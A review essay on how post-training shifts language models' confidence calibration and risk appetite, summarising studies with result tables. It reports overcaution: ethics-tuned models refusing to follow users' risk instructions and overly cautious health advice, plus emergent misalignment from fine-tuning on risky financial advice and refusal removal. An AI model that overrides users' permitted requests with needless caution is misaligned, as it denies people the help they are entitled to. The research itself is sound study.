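OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model less so. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on open-weight models, whose developers often publish both versions. The researchers ask both versions the same questions and check whether confidence and accuracy changed together.

### Six models before and after tuning

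*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. Earlier comparisons had given post-trained models a chat prompt and base models a plain one, which mixed the effects of training and format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore tested the post-trained models twice, once with the plain prompt and once in the chat format, which labels each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. They measured confidence from the token probabilities of the answer letters.

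| Model | Accuracy: base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, chat | ECE: base | Tuned, plain | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
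| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.5% and its ECE from 0.10 to 0.25, with most of both increases coming from tuning rather than the format. The effect of tuning on ECE varied widely between models, from an increase of 0.02 in the larger Llama to 0.32 in the smaller Gemma.

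ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so these figures alone don't prove overconfidence. But Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) plotted confidence against accuracy on MMLU for post-trained models from four families and found that confidence was consistently too high (*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*).

Accuracy rose in all six models, so this is mostly evidence that confidence and accuracy diverged, not that confidence changed while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3 30B comes closest to the latter, because tuning nearly tripled its ECE but raised its accuracy by only 0.7 points. That gain may be noise. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the table are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test of about 285 questions, five per subject, in which case 0.7 points would be two questions. Sampling noise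 can't explain the larger rises in ECE.

The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, so it can show that post-training changed the model's confidence, but not whether imitation, preference training or reinforcement learning caused the change.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly how likely each of the four options was to be correct. They used three formats: the probability of the token "true", a written percentage, and a seven-step verbal scale. The tuned version had a higher ECE than the base version in all 36 comparisons. However, the good calibration of the base models' token probabilities doesn't extend to the percentages they write, which had ECEs from 0.17 to 0.52.

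### More confidence in an answer labelled as its own

The same team showed models a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own. On MMLU the average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for written percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model in the experiment, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

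Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. In the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, depending on the format, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have produced higher confidence in the user's options. The researchers suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own output, since it would have given a different answer if it had favoured one. But the model had often not chosen the answers shown as its own, because the researchers put every option in the assistant's turn, including those the model would have rejected.

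The proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is. This requires no retraining and works on closed models. On MMLU, it lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the format.

It may help less in practice, for several reasons. Three quarters of the answers in the MMLU test are wrong by design, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve the score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where the models produced their own answers, the two largest Qwen and Gemma models barely changed. The prompts also differed slightly beyond the label. For instance, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The team reports ECE and Brier scores but no separate measure of discrimination, so it is unclear whether the lowered confidence separates right answers from wrong ones any better.

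### Which kind of training changes confidence

Luo and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the research institute Ai2 had published from successive stages of post-training. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE was 14.9% after imitation, 25.1% after preference training and 25.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Nearly all of this deterioration came with preference training, as one would expect if it sharpens token probabilities. Luo and colleagues don't give the accuracy at each stage, so the size of the confidence shift is uncertain.

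In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in three ways, separately rather than in sequence, on the same questions from seven tasks. For classification, they measured confidence by the token probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The last two columns of the table below cover only the least confident tenth of each version's answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

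| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | BoolQ: lowest tenth, confidence | BoolQ: lowest tenth, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 94% | 55% |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 61% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 97% | 60% |
| Preference training | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 97% | 58% |

Before the extra training, even the model's least certain BoolQ answers had an average confidence of 94%, though only slightly more than half were right. Of the three training methods, only imitation corrected this overconfidence.

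Xie and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that reinforcement and preference training "degraded" confidence. ECE fell slightly under both, which they attribute to the higher accuracy, and only preference training lowered the AUROC. The starting model had also been through reinforcement learning already. The experiment is therefore good evidence that imitation can correct a model's overconfidence, but weak evidence about what caused it. Preference training may also have been at a disadvantage, because the "rejected" response on the mathematics and trivia questions was an empty string, so the model could learn to prefer any answer to none without learning which answers are right.

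On one of the seven tasks, TriviaQA without supporting documents, imitation cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.050 even though accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. Xie and colleagues also built a system that looks up documents only when confidence falls below a threshold, and the better-calibrated model made it easier to control how often the system did so. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly every confidence was close to 0 or 1. With the imitation-trained model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

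#### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

For models that reason at length, the best training method depends on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first imitated a stronger model's correct solutions, and the second was rewarded for right answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match a stronger model's token probabilities at every step.

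The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. They tested whether this score, taken before any reasoning, predicted which problems the model would solve. They also sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among only the tenth with the highest confidence after the reasoning.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote of the most confident tenth |
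|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reinforcement-trained model's initial confidence had an AUROC of 0.320, which means it was usually higher on problems the model went on to fail than on those it solved. The figure was even lower (0.255) on MATH500, the largest of the four benchmarks, so small samples don't explain this. After reasoning, however, this model was the only one of the three whose confidence improved the vote. The distilled model's confidence became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones towards the end.

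Confidence measured during reasoning was most useful in the model trained by imitation. When Li, Du and colleagues stopped low-confidence solutions early, this model used only 30% of the tokens, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 18.8% to 26.9%.

Their score is not a probability, so these results measure discrimination and provide little evidence about calibration. They are compatible with Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that the final answer token almost always has a probability near 1, because an average over hundreds of reasoning tokens can vary even when the final token's probability doesn't.

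#### Confidence copied from a teacher that has seen the answer

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra help, such as a worked demonstration or the correct solution. A teacher with the solution in its prompt can justifiably report nearly 100% confidence, but the student learns to report the same confidence without having the solution.

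On science questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average stated confidence from 90% to 97%. Because accuracy rose more, the gap between the two narrowed from 59 points to 48 in Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that distillation widens it. The damage is clearer on tasks that use software tools, where the probability that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09. This measure counts ties as failures, and with average confidence at 99.6% there must have been many ties.

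Their correction changes only the confidence in the training text. They have the student attempt each question several times and replace the teacher's stated confidence with the share of attempts that succeeded. On the tool tasks, the corrected model had an accuracy of 70.6% and an average confidence of 69.9%, compared with 67.6% and 99.6% under ordinary distillation. Confidence fell by about thirty points while accuracy changed by only three, which is about as close as this literature comes to a change in confidence alone. The corrected model still had an ECE of 0.23, so overconfidence on some answers was offsetting underconfidence on others in the average.

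### Reasoning models and the loss of "I don't know"

Training a model to reason at length seems to make its stated confidence more accurate on problems that need reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found reasoning models better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. It attributes the gain to the reasoning, during which a model can revise its confidence. It also reports that ordinary models improve when examples in the prompt lead them to reason the same way. The gain may therefore depend less on the new weights than on the extra text the model produces.

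*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found the same improvement on reasoning tasks but not on factual recall. It compared models with the same architecture but different post-training. On AIME problems, the ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant was right 11% of the time, with an ECE of 0.76. A version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was right 47% of the time, with an ECE of 0.34. If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence fell only from about 87% to 81%, so most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy.

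On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, accuracy hardly changed (6.0% and 5.7%), while ECE rose from 0.63 to 0.72. The reasoning model also declined to answer far less often. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, the number of unattempted questions fell from 1,136 to 102 at this size and from 2,492 to 76 in the 32-billion-parameter models. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, so part of the increase may come from hard questions that the ordinary assistant would have skipped, but a user would still receive many more confident wrong answers.

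The effect on calibration may be limited to small models. On SimpleQA, the full DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant (30% against 21%), and better calibrated (0.32 against 0.52, where lower is better). But it too left far fewer questions unanswered (81 against 480).

### Recalibrating against the base model

If post-training inflates confidence while the base model stays calibrated, the base model can serve as a reference for correcting its successor. Luo and colleagues do this with temperature scaling, which normally requires questions with known answers. Their method needs only the questions. It chooses the temperature $T$ that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's:

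$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_{x \in A} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}(x;T)\bigr)$$

The set $A$ contains only questions on which both models choose the same answer. When they disagree, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer and is a poor guide to whether the tuned model is right. Suppose the tuned model picks B and the base model gives B a probability of 20%. Raising the temperature lowers the tuned model's probability for B towards 25%, the value for an even spread over four options, so it can never reach 20%. The best temperature for that question is therefore infinite. Including enough such questions would leave the tuned model badly underconfident.

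The method lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.7% achieved by ordinary temperature scaling with a small set of labelled questions. For Ai2's preference-trained Llama, ECE on the medical questions fell from 25.1% to 5.4%. Changing the temperature can't change a model's top answer, so most of the calibration error in these models came from the scale of their probabilities rather than from which answers they chose.

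The reference model doesn't have to be the tuned model's own base version. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-3-12B to recalibrate OpenAI's GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's ECE on the medical questions fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. This makes the method more useful, but an unrelated base model indicates how hard a question is rather than how confident GPT-4o was before post-training.

The base versions of proprietary models are generally not available, so outsiders can't run a true before-and-after test and usually have to rely on a borrowed reference. Zhang and colleagues measured stated confidence on science questions in released models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and found that almost all were overconfident. Without the base versions, these results can't show whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

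### Training a model to judge itself

Post-training can also improve calibration with almost no effect on accuracy. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on factual questions, with a reward of correctness minus a Brier penalty, equivalent to that of Damani and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

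The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer 35.8% confidence would score 0.230, so the trained model had learned to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than only lowering its confidence. The model wrote its confidence as a number both before and after training, so this comparison is cleaner than most.

Others have had less success with this reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts on Qwen3-14B, the longest lasting 437 steps. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The attempts involved little tuning, so they don't show that the reward can't work on this model. Supervised training from the same starting point, with confidence targets taken from the model's internal activity, reduced ECE to 0.031.

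A reward with a Brier penalty can also lower accuracy. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% on science questions with the penalty and 74.5% with a reward for correctness alone.

Combining supervised calibration with reinforcement learning may work best. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that supervised calibration before reinforcement learning improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC under all five confidence rewards it tested, without lowering average accuracy. Supervised calibration alone was less reliable. On unfamiliar kinds of question, it lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, which means the model got worse at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its incorrect ones.

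In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of the training data.

The size of that improvement is hard to interpret because the method of measuring confidence also changed. Before training, the models wrote their confidence as a number, whereas afterwards the researchers used a probe, a simple formula that converts the network's internal activity into a score. Some of the gain may therefore reflect information that the models already contained before training but didn't express in the numbers they wrote. The trained networks also can no longer answer questions, so they could only serve as a separate gauge of the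 original model's reliability.

The probe predicted accuracy better on questions close to the training data. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, its predictions for Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. On unfamiliar medical topics, they correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Consistency here means how strongly the model's probabilities favour a single option, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested models on entirely different datasets. Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when a model is usually right, but when a model reliably picks the same wrong option, the probe predicts high accuracy for the errors a user most needs a warning about.

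## Risk appetite measured before and after fine-tuning

Most studies of risk appetite in language models use tests that economists developed for people. Researchers ask a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and compare its choices. These tests can detect a change in preference, but a change in competence has to be tested separately.

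### Questionnaires, lotteries and fitted utility functions

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave five tests to 50 models and repeated each question 100 times. In one test the model classifies itself as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and in another it rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The other three tests require decisions. In the first of these, the model has $10 and may bet any part of it on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet all ten. The second offers six options, from a sure payoff of 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. The average payoff rises to 36 by the fifth option, and the sixth has the same average with a wider spread, so only a risk-seeking model would prefer it to the fifth. In the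 third, the model divides money between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds.

Wang and colleagues used a 13-question scale from personal finance, with totals ranging from 13 to 47. One question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. Choosing the cash scores 1 point, and choosing the 5% chance scores 4. The 5% chance is worth $5,000 on average, more than any other option, so a risk-neutral person would choose it. Wang and colleagues describe models in the scale's "average" band as risk-neutral, but "average" there means typical for a person, and most people are somewhat risk-averse.

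Choices between lotteries allow a finer measurement, because a researcher can look for the utility function that best explains them. The usual assumption is that the chooser tends to take the option with the higher expected utility but sometimes doesn't:

$$P(\text{risky}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,[U(R) - U(S)]}}$$

Here $U(R)$ and $U(S)$ are the expected utilities of the risky and safe options. A large $k$ means the chooser almost always takes the option with the higher utility, and a $k$ near zero means it chooses almost at random.

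The fitting procedure returns a best curve even for choices that follow no utility function. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each fitted function on choices left out of the fitting. They warn that many earlier studies interpreted the curve without closely checking its fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best function predicted 69.6% of the base model's choices and 93.9% of the instruction-tuned version's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 74.9% and 82.7%. Instruction tuning made both models' choices more systematic. The base Llama's choices were predicted so poorly that a "risk aversion" estimated from them would mean little.

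A utility function must fit a model's choices well to describe its risk appetite, but a good fit does not prove that it does. If a model takes the safe option on 90% of questions, the rule "always choose the safe option" predicts 90% of its choices without any utility function. A poor fit is also ambiguous, because the model may follow a rule outside the families tested or choose partly at random.

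### Tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

The best-known early result comes from *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), a previous version of the Ouyang study. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with few built-in safeguards, on examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers, and then on all three kinds together. Before this training, the model mostly called itself risk-neutral. After training on all three kinds, it called itself risk-averse in 98% of its replies.

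The 2025 version repeats the experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. The paper calls this the base model, but it had already learned to follow instructions, so the comparison is between an assistant and a more heavily tuned assistant. The combined training set held only 178 questions, yet every tuned variant now described itself as risk-averse every time. The variant trained on all three aims also made more cautious decisions:

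| Test | Before | After training on all three aims |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Bet out of $100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Option chosen (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.05 | 2 |
| Allocation to stocks (0–10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The 2024 version also included a forecasting task, in which the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored each company's future capital spending. The mean score fell from 0.124 for the untuned model to 0.050 after training for harmlessness and 0.001 after training on all three aims. This fall is better evidence of lower optimism than of lower risk appetite, because forecasting a company's spending doesn't involve choosing between risks.

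Fine-tuning changed the quality of the model's forecasts as well as its outlook. The untuned model's scores predicted actual spending two quarters later. Training on any single aim significantly improved the prediction, but after training on all three, the scores had no statistically significant relationship with later spending unless the regression also controlled for the ethical content of the transcripts. If a model scores nearly every company zero, its scores can't be used to tell which companies will expand.

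Ouyang and colleagues found that the five models they tuned changed only modestly on a general intelligence test, by four to eight points up or down. Mistral's sentiment score, however, fell from 70% to 17%. They suggest that the model may have become more pessimistic. But the score comes from a set of ability tests, so the fall may also mean that Mistral became worse at judging sentiment.

#### Does the caution survive instructions?

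Ouyang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training creates a caution that prompts can't easily override. They told each version of Mistral to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse before it chose how much of $10 to bet. The untuned model bet $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78, respectively. The model trained on all three aims bet nothing in all three cases.

The variant trained only for harmlessness doesn't fit this conclusion. It bet $9.00, $4.39 and $0.10, so it responded to the instructions more strongly than the untuned model. The variant trained for all three aims hardly responded in either direction. When it divided money between stocks and bonds, it put 3.92, 3.43 and 3.61 into stocks, slightly more under the risk-averse instruction than the neutral one. A model that has stopped following such instructions would produce the same pattern as one with a fixed preference for safety.

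#### How far the cause is known

Ouyang and colleagues estimate from the five tuned models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, that a 10% rise in ethics scores lowers risk appetite by 2% to 8%. They ran 500 trials per model and test, but each model has only one change in ethics score, so the estimate depends on five data points. Among released models, the safer ones tended to be more risk-averse, though the safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in the risk-aversion ranking.

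The main comparison is also between tuned and untuned models. Another version of the model, tuned on the same number of ordinary answers without ethical content, would show whether the ethical content matters or whether almost any small dataset of careful prose would have the same effect. The experiment is good evidence that a little fine-tuning can greatly change a small model's choices, but weaker evidence about which feature of the training data caused the change.

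### When caution is a mistake

Ouyang and colleagues warn that companies relying on heavily tuned models may invest too little. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about health advice. They argue that a "better safe than sorry" reply can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder by encouraging them to keep checking for symptoms, dwell on remote dangers and see doctors unnecessarily. They think developers try to maximise safety when they should balance it against other values, such as reasonableness, and that some of the caution protects developers from liability more than it protects users.

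Their evidence is slight. They asked three chatbots 21 questions, and one author labelled the replies. A second rater labelled ten of the replies and agreed only moderately with the first. The questions tested only for excessive caution, so the results can't show whether a less cautious chatbot would be safer overall. The study also didn't measure harm to users.

The forecasts are stronger evidence of underinvestment than the lotteries. Companies' later spending can show that a forecast of flat spending was wrong, but betting $1 out of $10 on a favourable gamble is a mistake only for a client who would have wanted to bet more.

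### Default scores and the range that prompts can reach

Ordinary instruction tuning changed default risk scores less than the training in the Ouyang experiments did. Wang and colleagues gave their questionnaire to six models with prompts that were neutral, urged caution or encouraged risk-taking. They used five wordings of each prompt and averaged over 20 runs.

| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Aggressive |
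|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

Llama's neutral score fell only slightly after instruction tuning, from 27.8 to 25.6, but the range between the cautious and aggressive prompts widened from 21–31 to 15–42, which covers most of the scale. Testing with a neutral prompt alone would have missed this larger change. Qwen's neutral score fell by four points, and its range widened from 18–38 to 16–45. The Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had almost exactly the base model's range, so not every kind of post-training widens it.

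The base models' "average" scores may reflect random answers rather than a moderate attitude to risk. Someone who answered at random would score about 30, the midpoint of the scale, and the base Llama scored 27.8 with the neutral prompt and 31.2 with the aggressive one. The utility function fitted to its answers also matched them poorly, which suggests that they had little to do with the risks in the question.

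Instruction tuning made these models more responsive to requests to be bold or cautious, whereas training Mistral on all three ethical aims made it almost unresponsive. This may be because instruction tuning uses large, varied sets of requests, while the Mistral training set was tiny and included refusals of dangerous requests.

### Reasoning models and expected payoffs

Training for reasoning appears to move models towards risk neutrality. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between two uncertain options. They varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They also presented the odds either as stated probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes.

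The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. Conversational models often chose differently when the researchers swapped the options, restated gains as losses or asked for an explanation, while reasoning models changed much less. Replacing stated probabilities with a list of outcomes also had a large effect on conversational models and usually a moderate one on reasoning models.

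Open-weight models allow something close to a before-and-after comparison. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B made choices much closer to the payoff maximiser's than the ordinary assistant version did, and the reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B were also closer to it than their counterparts. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is probably the key difference. These pairs don't fully isolate the effect of that training, because a reasoning model also writes more before it answers, and the extra text may be what lets it work out the averages.

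This change could be in competence or in risk appetite, and it is hard to tell which. A model needs skill to calculate an average payoff, but choosing by the average alone, which Ge and colleagues call "rational", is a preference. Training a model to do the calculation may also teach it to disregard the spread of outcomes, which some clients care about a great deal.

The experiment used only three basic pairs of options. The researchers say this selection probably explains why people's choices had a correlation of just 0.14 with the payoff maximiser's, so the figure shouldn't be read as a general measure of human behaviour.

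These results may help explain why Mikaelson and colleagues found recent models mostly close to risk-neutral, while Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. Buchanan and Foster chose models without a reasoning mode, which replied with a single token and so could not write out calculations. Wang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a general move towards risk neutrality. The straight line that describes a risk-neutral chooser was among the functions that failed to fit the Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models often got stuck in their reasoning and gave no final answer, so small reasoning models may simply be less reliable.

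### Portfolio menus and the stability of preferences

Buchanan and Foster asked for choices between portfolios with a stated average return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent. They summarised each model's risk aversion as a single number $\beta$ in the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

A higher $\beta$ means a larger penalty for risk. The estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. Suppose a client must choose between a portfolio with a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation, and one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. The formula favours the riskier portfolio whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.0054, so Qwen would recommend the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

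Before interpreting these numbers, Buchanan and Foster tested whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model favoured it. The models also rarely ranked portfolios in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A).

The models were much less consistent when the options were the same. When offered identical portfolios labelled A and B, Qwen3-14B put nearly all its probability on one label, while Llama-3.1-8B split it about 58 to 42. Buchanan and Foster find that this bias matters only when the options are identical or nearly so. To remove it from their other measurements, they presented each menu in both orders and averaged the results. This makes the estimates of $\beta$ cleaner, but a user who asks once sees the options in only one order.

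Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should not have changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The average score on this test corresponds to a change in those odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 and about 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Llama looks more stable here partly because its choice probabilities respond weakly to everything. A one-percentage-point advantage in utility raises the log-odds that Llama chooses a portfolio by 0.039, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. Dividing by these sensitivities shows that the irrelevant portfolio shifted Llama's relative valuation of the other two by the equivalent of roughly four percentage points of return, and Gemma's by roughly two. A model whose choice probabilities respond weakly can therefore score well on stability even when its underlying preferences are less stable.

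### Training towards a chosen risk appetite

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to set a model's risk appetite deliberately. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B towards two values of $\beta$, 0.0001 (almost risk-neutral) and 0.0045. They measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on menus not used in training. Both versions were less risk-averse than the original model, which had a $\beta$ of 0.009.

The training also made the model's choices far more decisive. Before training, if one portfolio was better by one percentage point of utility, the model chose it about 51% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 73% in the almost risk-neutral version and 67% in the other. This was intended, since the training targets specified the strength of each preference as well as its direction. But an observer who saw only how often the model chose the riskier portfolio could confuse this decisiveness, which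 resembles confidence, with $\beta$, which describes the trade-off between risk and return.

Wang and colleagues trained six models towards each of six utility functions. Under one strongly risk-seeking function, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing is worth as much as 17.8 tokens for certain. They first put up to 40 example choices in the prompt, but this did not improve the match to the target function. Supervised training on the choices worked better, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually worked better still. After DPO, the instruction-tuned Llama matched 98.3% of the risk-seeking function's choices on new questions, close to the 99.9% that the function itself would predict.

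On a questionnaire covering five areas of life, the trained models differed most in financial risk-taking and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social matters. The most risk-seeking model also rated risks as less severe, although Wang and colleagues had trained it only on choices with stated odds. Training aimed purely at risk appetite may therefore also make an advisor more optimistic.

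#### A risk profile with unchanged exam scores

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) comes closest to changing risk behaviour alone. The researchers used DPO to train two assistants, Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, to answer as people with different risk profiles. Each training example paired a description of a person with two statements, one that suited the person's attitude to risk and one that didn't.

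They tested the result with prospect theory, a model of choice that treats gains and losses differently. Its parameter $\lambda$ is roughly the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, so a risk-averse person should have a higher $\lambda$ than a risk-seeking one. Before training, Llama showed the reverse, with a $\lambda$ of 0.32 when it played risk-averse people and 0.42 when it played risk-seeking ones. After training, $\lambda$ was 0.55 for the risk-averse roles and 0.16 for the risk-seeking ones. The parameter for gains hardly changed. Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions was 67.9% before training and 68.0% after, and OLMo's stayed at 61.6%.

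This is good evidence that training can change a model's risk behaviour without damaging its general knowledge. But MMLU accuracy doesn't measure calibration or forecasting skill, so those may have changed unnoticed. The experiment also tested how well a model imitates other people, not its default risk appetite. Even after training, Llama gave losses less weight than gains when it played a risk-averse person.

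The method also has a weakness for an advisor meant to serve individual clients, because Liu and colleagues took the risk profiles for training from the models' own guesses about each person. Llama classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men, so training on those labels would reinforce the stereotype.

### Training on risky financial advice

Researchers have also fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, usually to study misbehaviour rather than risk appetite. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used such data to create models with harmful tendencies well beyond the training examples, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Further training the models to answer consistently across samples or wordings generally reduced it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, count misbehaviour as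 emergent only if it falls outside the subject of the training data. They exclude test questions on that subject, compare most models with versions trained on good answers to the same prompts, and check for lost capability. By this definition, riskier investment recommendations fall within the training subject and may reflect a greater risk appetite, while deception or dangerous advice on other subjects is broader misbehaviour. Their benchmark covers eight behaviours, none of which is risk-taking, so a high score is not evidence of a greater risk appetite. Even reckless investment advice may not reflect one, because a risk-seeking advisor accepts more uncertainty for the chance of a larger gain, whereas a harmful advisor might recommend something with no such chance. A choice between two lotteries, one of which pays less in every outcome, would help to distinguish them, since a risk-seeking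 model should still reject the worse lottery.

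## Experiments that edit a model's weights or activations

Some researchers edit models to change the models' confidence or appetite for risk. Others edit models for a different purpose, such as removing refusals or replacing facts, and then look for side effects on confidence and optimism.

### Refusal removal and stock-market calls

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, the independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła tested whether refusal removal, which stops a model from declining requests, also changes its judgement on a task with nothing to refuse. Fafuła runs a simulated fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in which language models play analysts, debaters and managers. For 60 companies over 18 weeks in 2026, Fafuła saved the analysts' briefs and the debate transcript, then gave the same material to each tested model. Each model had to predict whether the share price would rise or fall, state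 its confidence, list the risks and write one sentence against its own decision.

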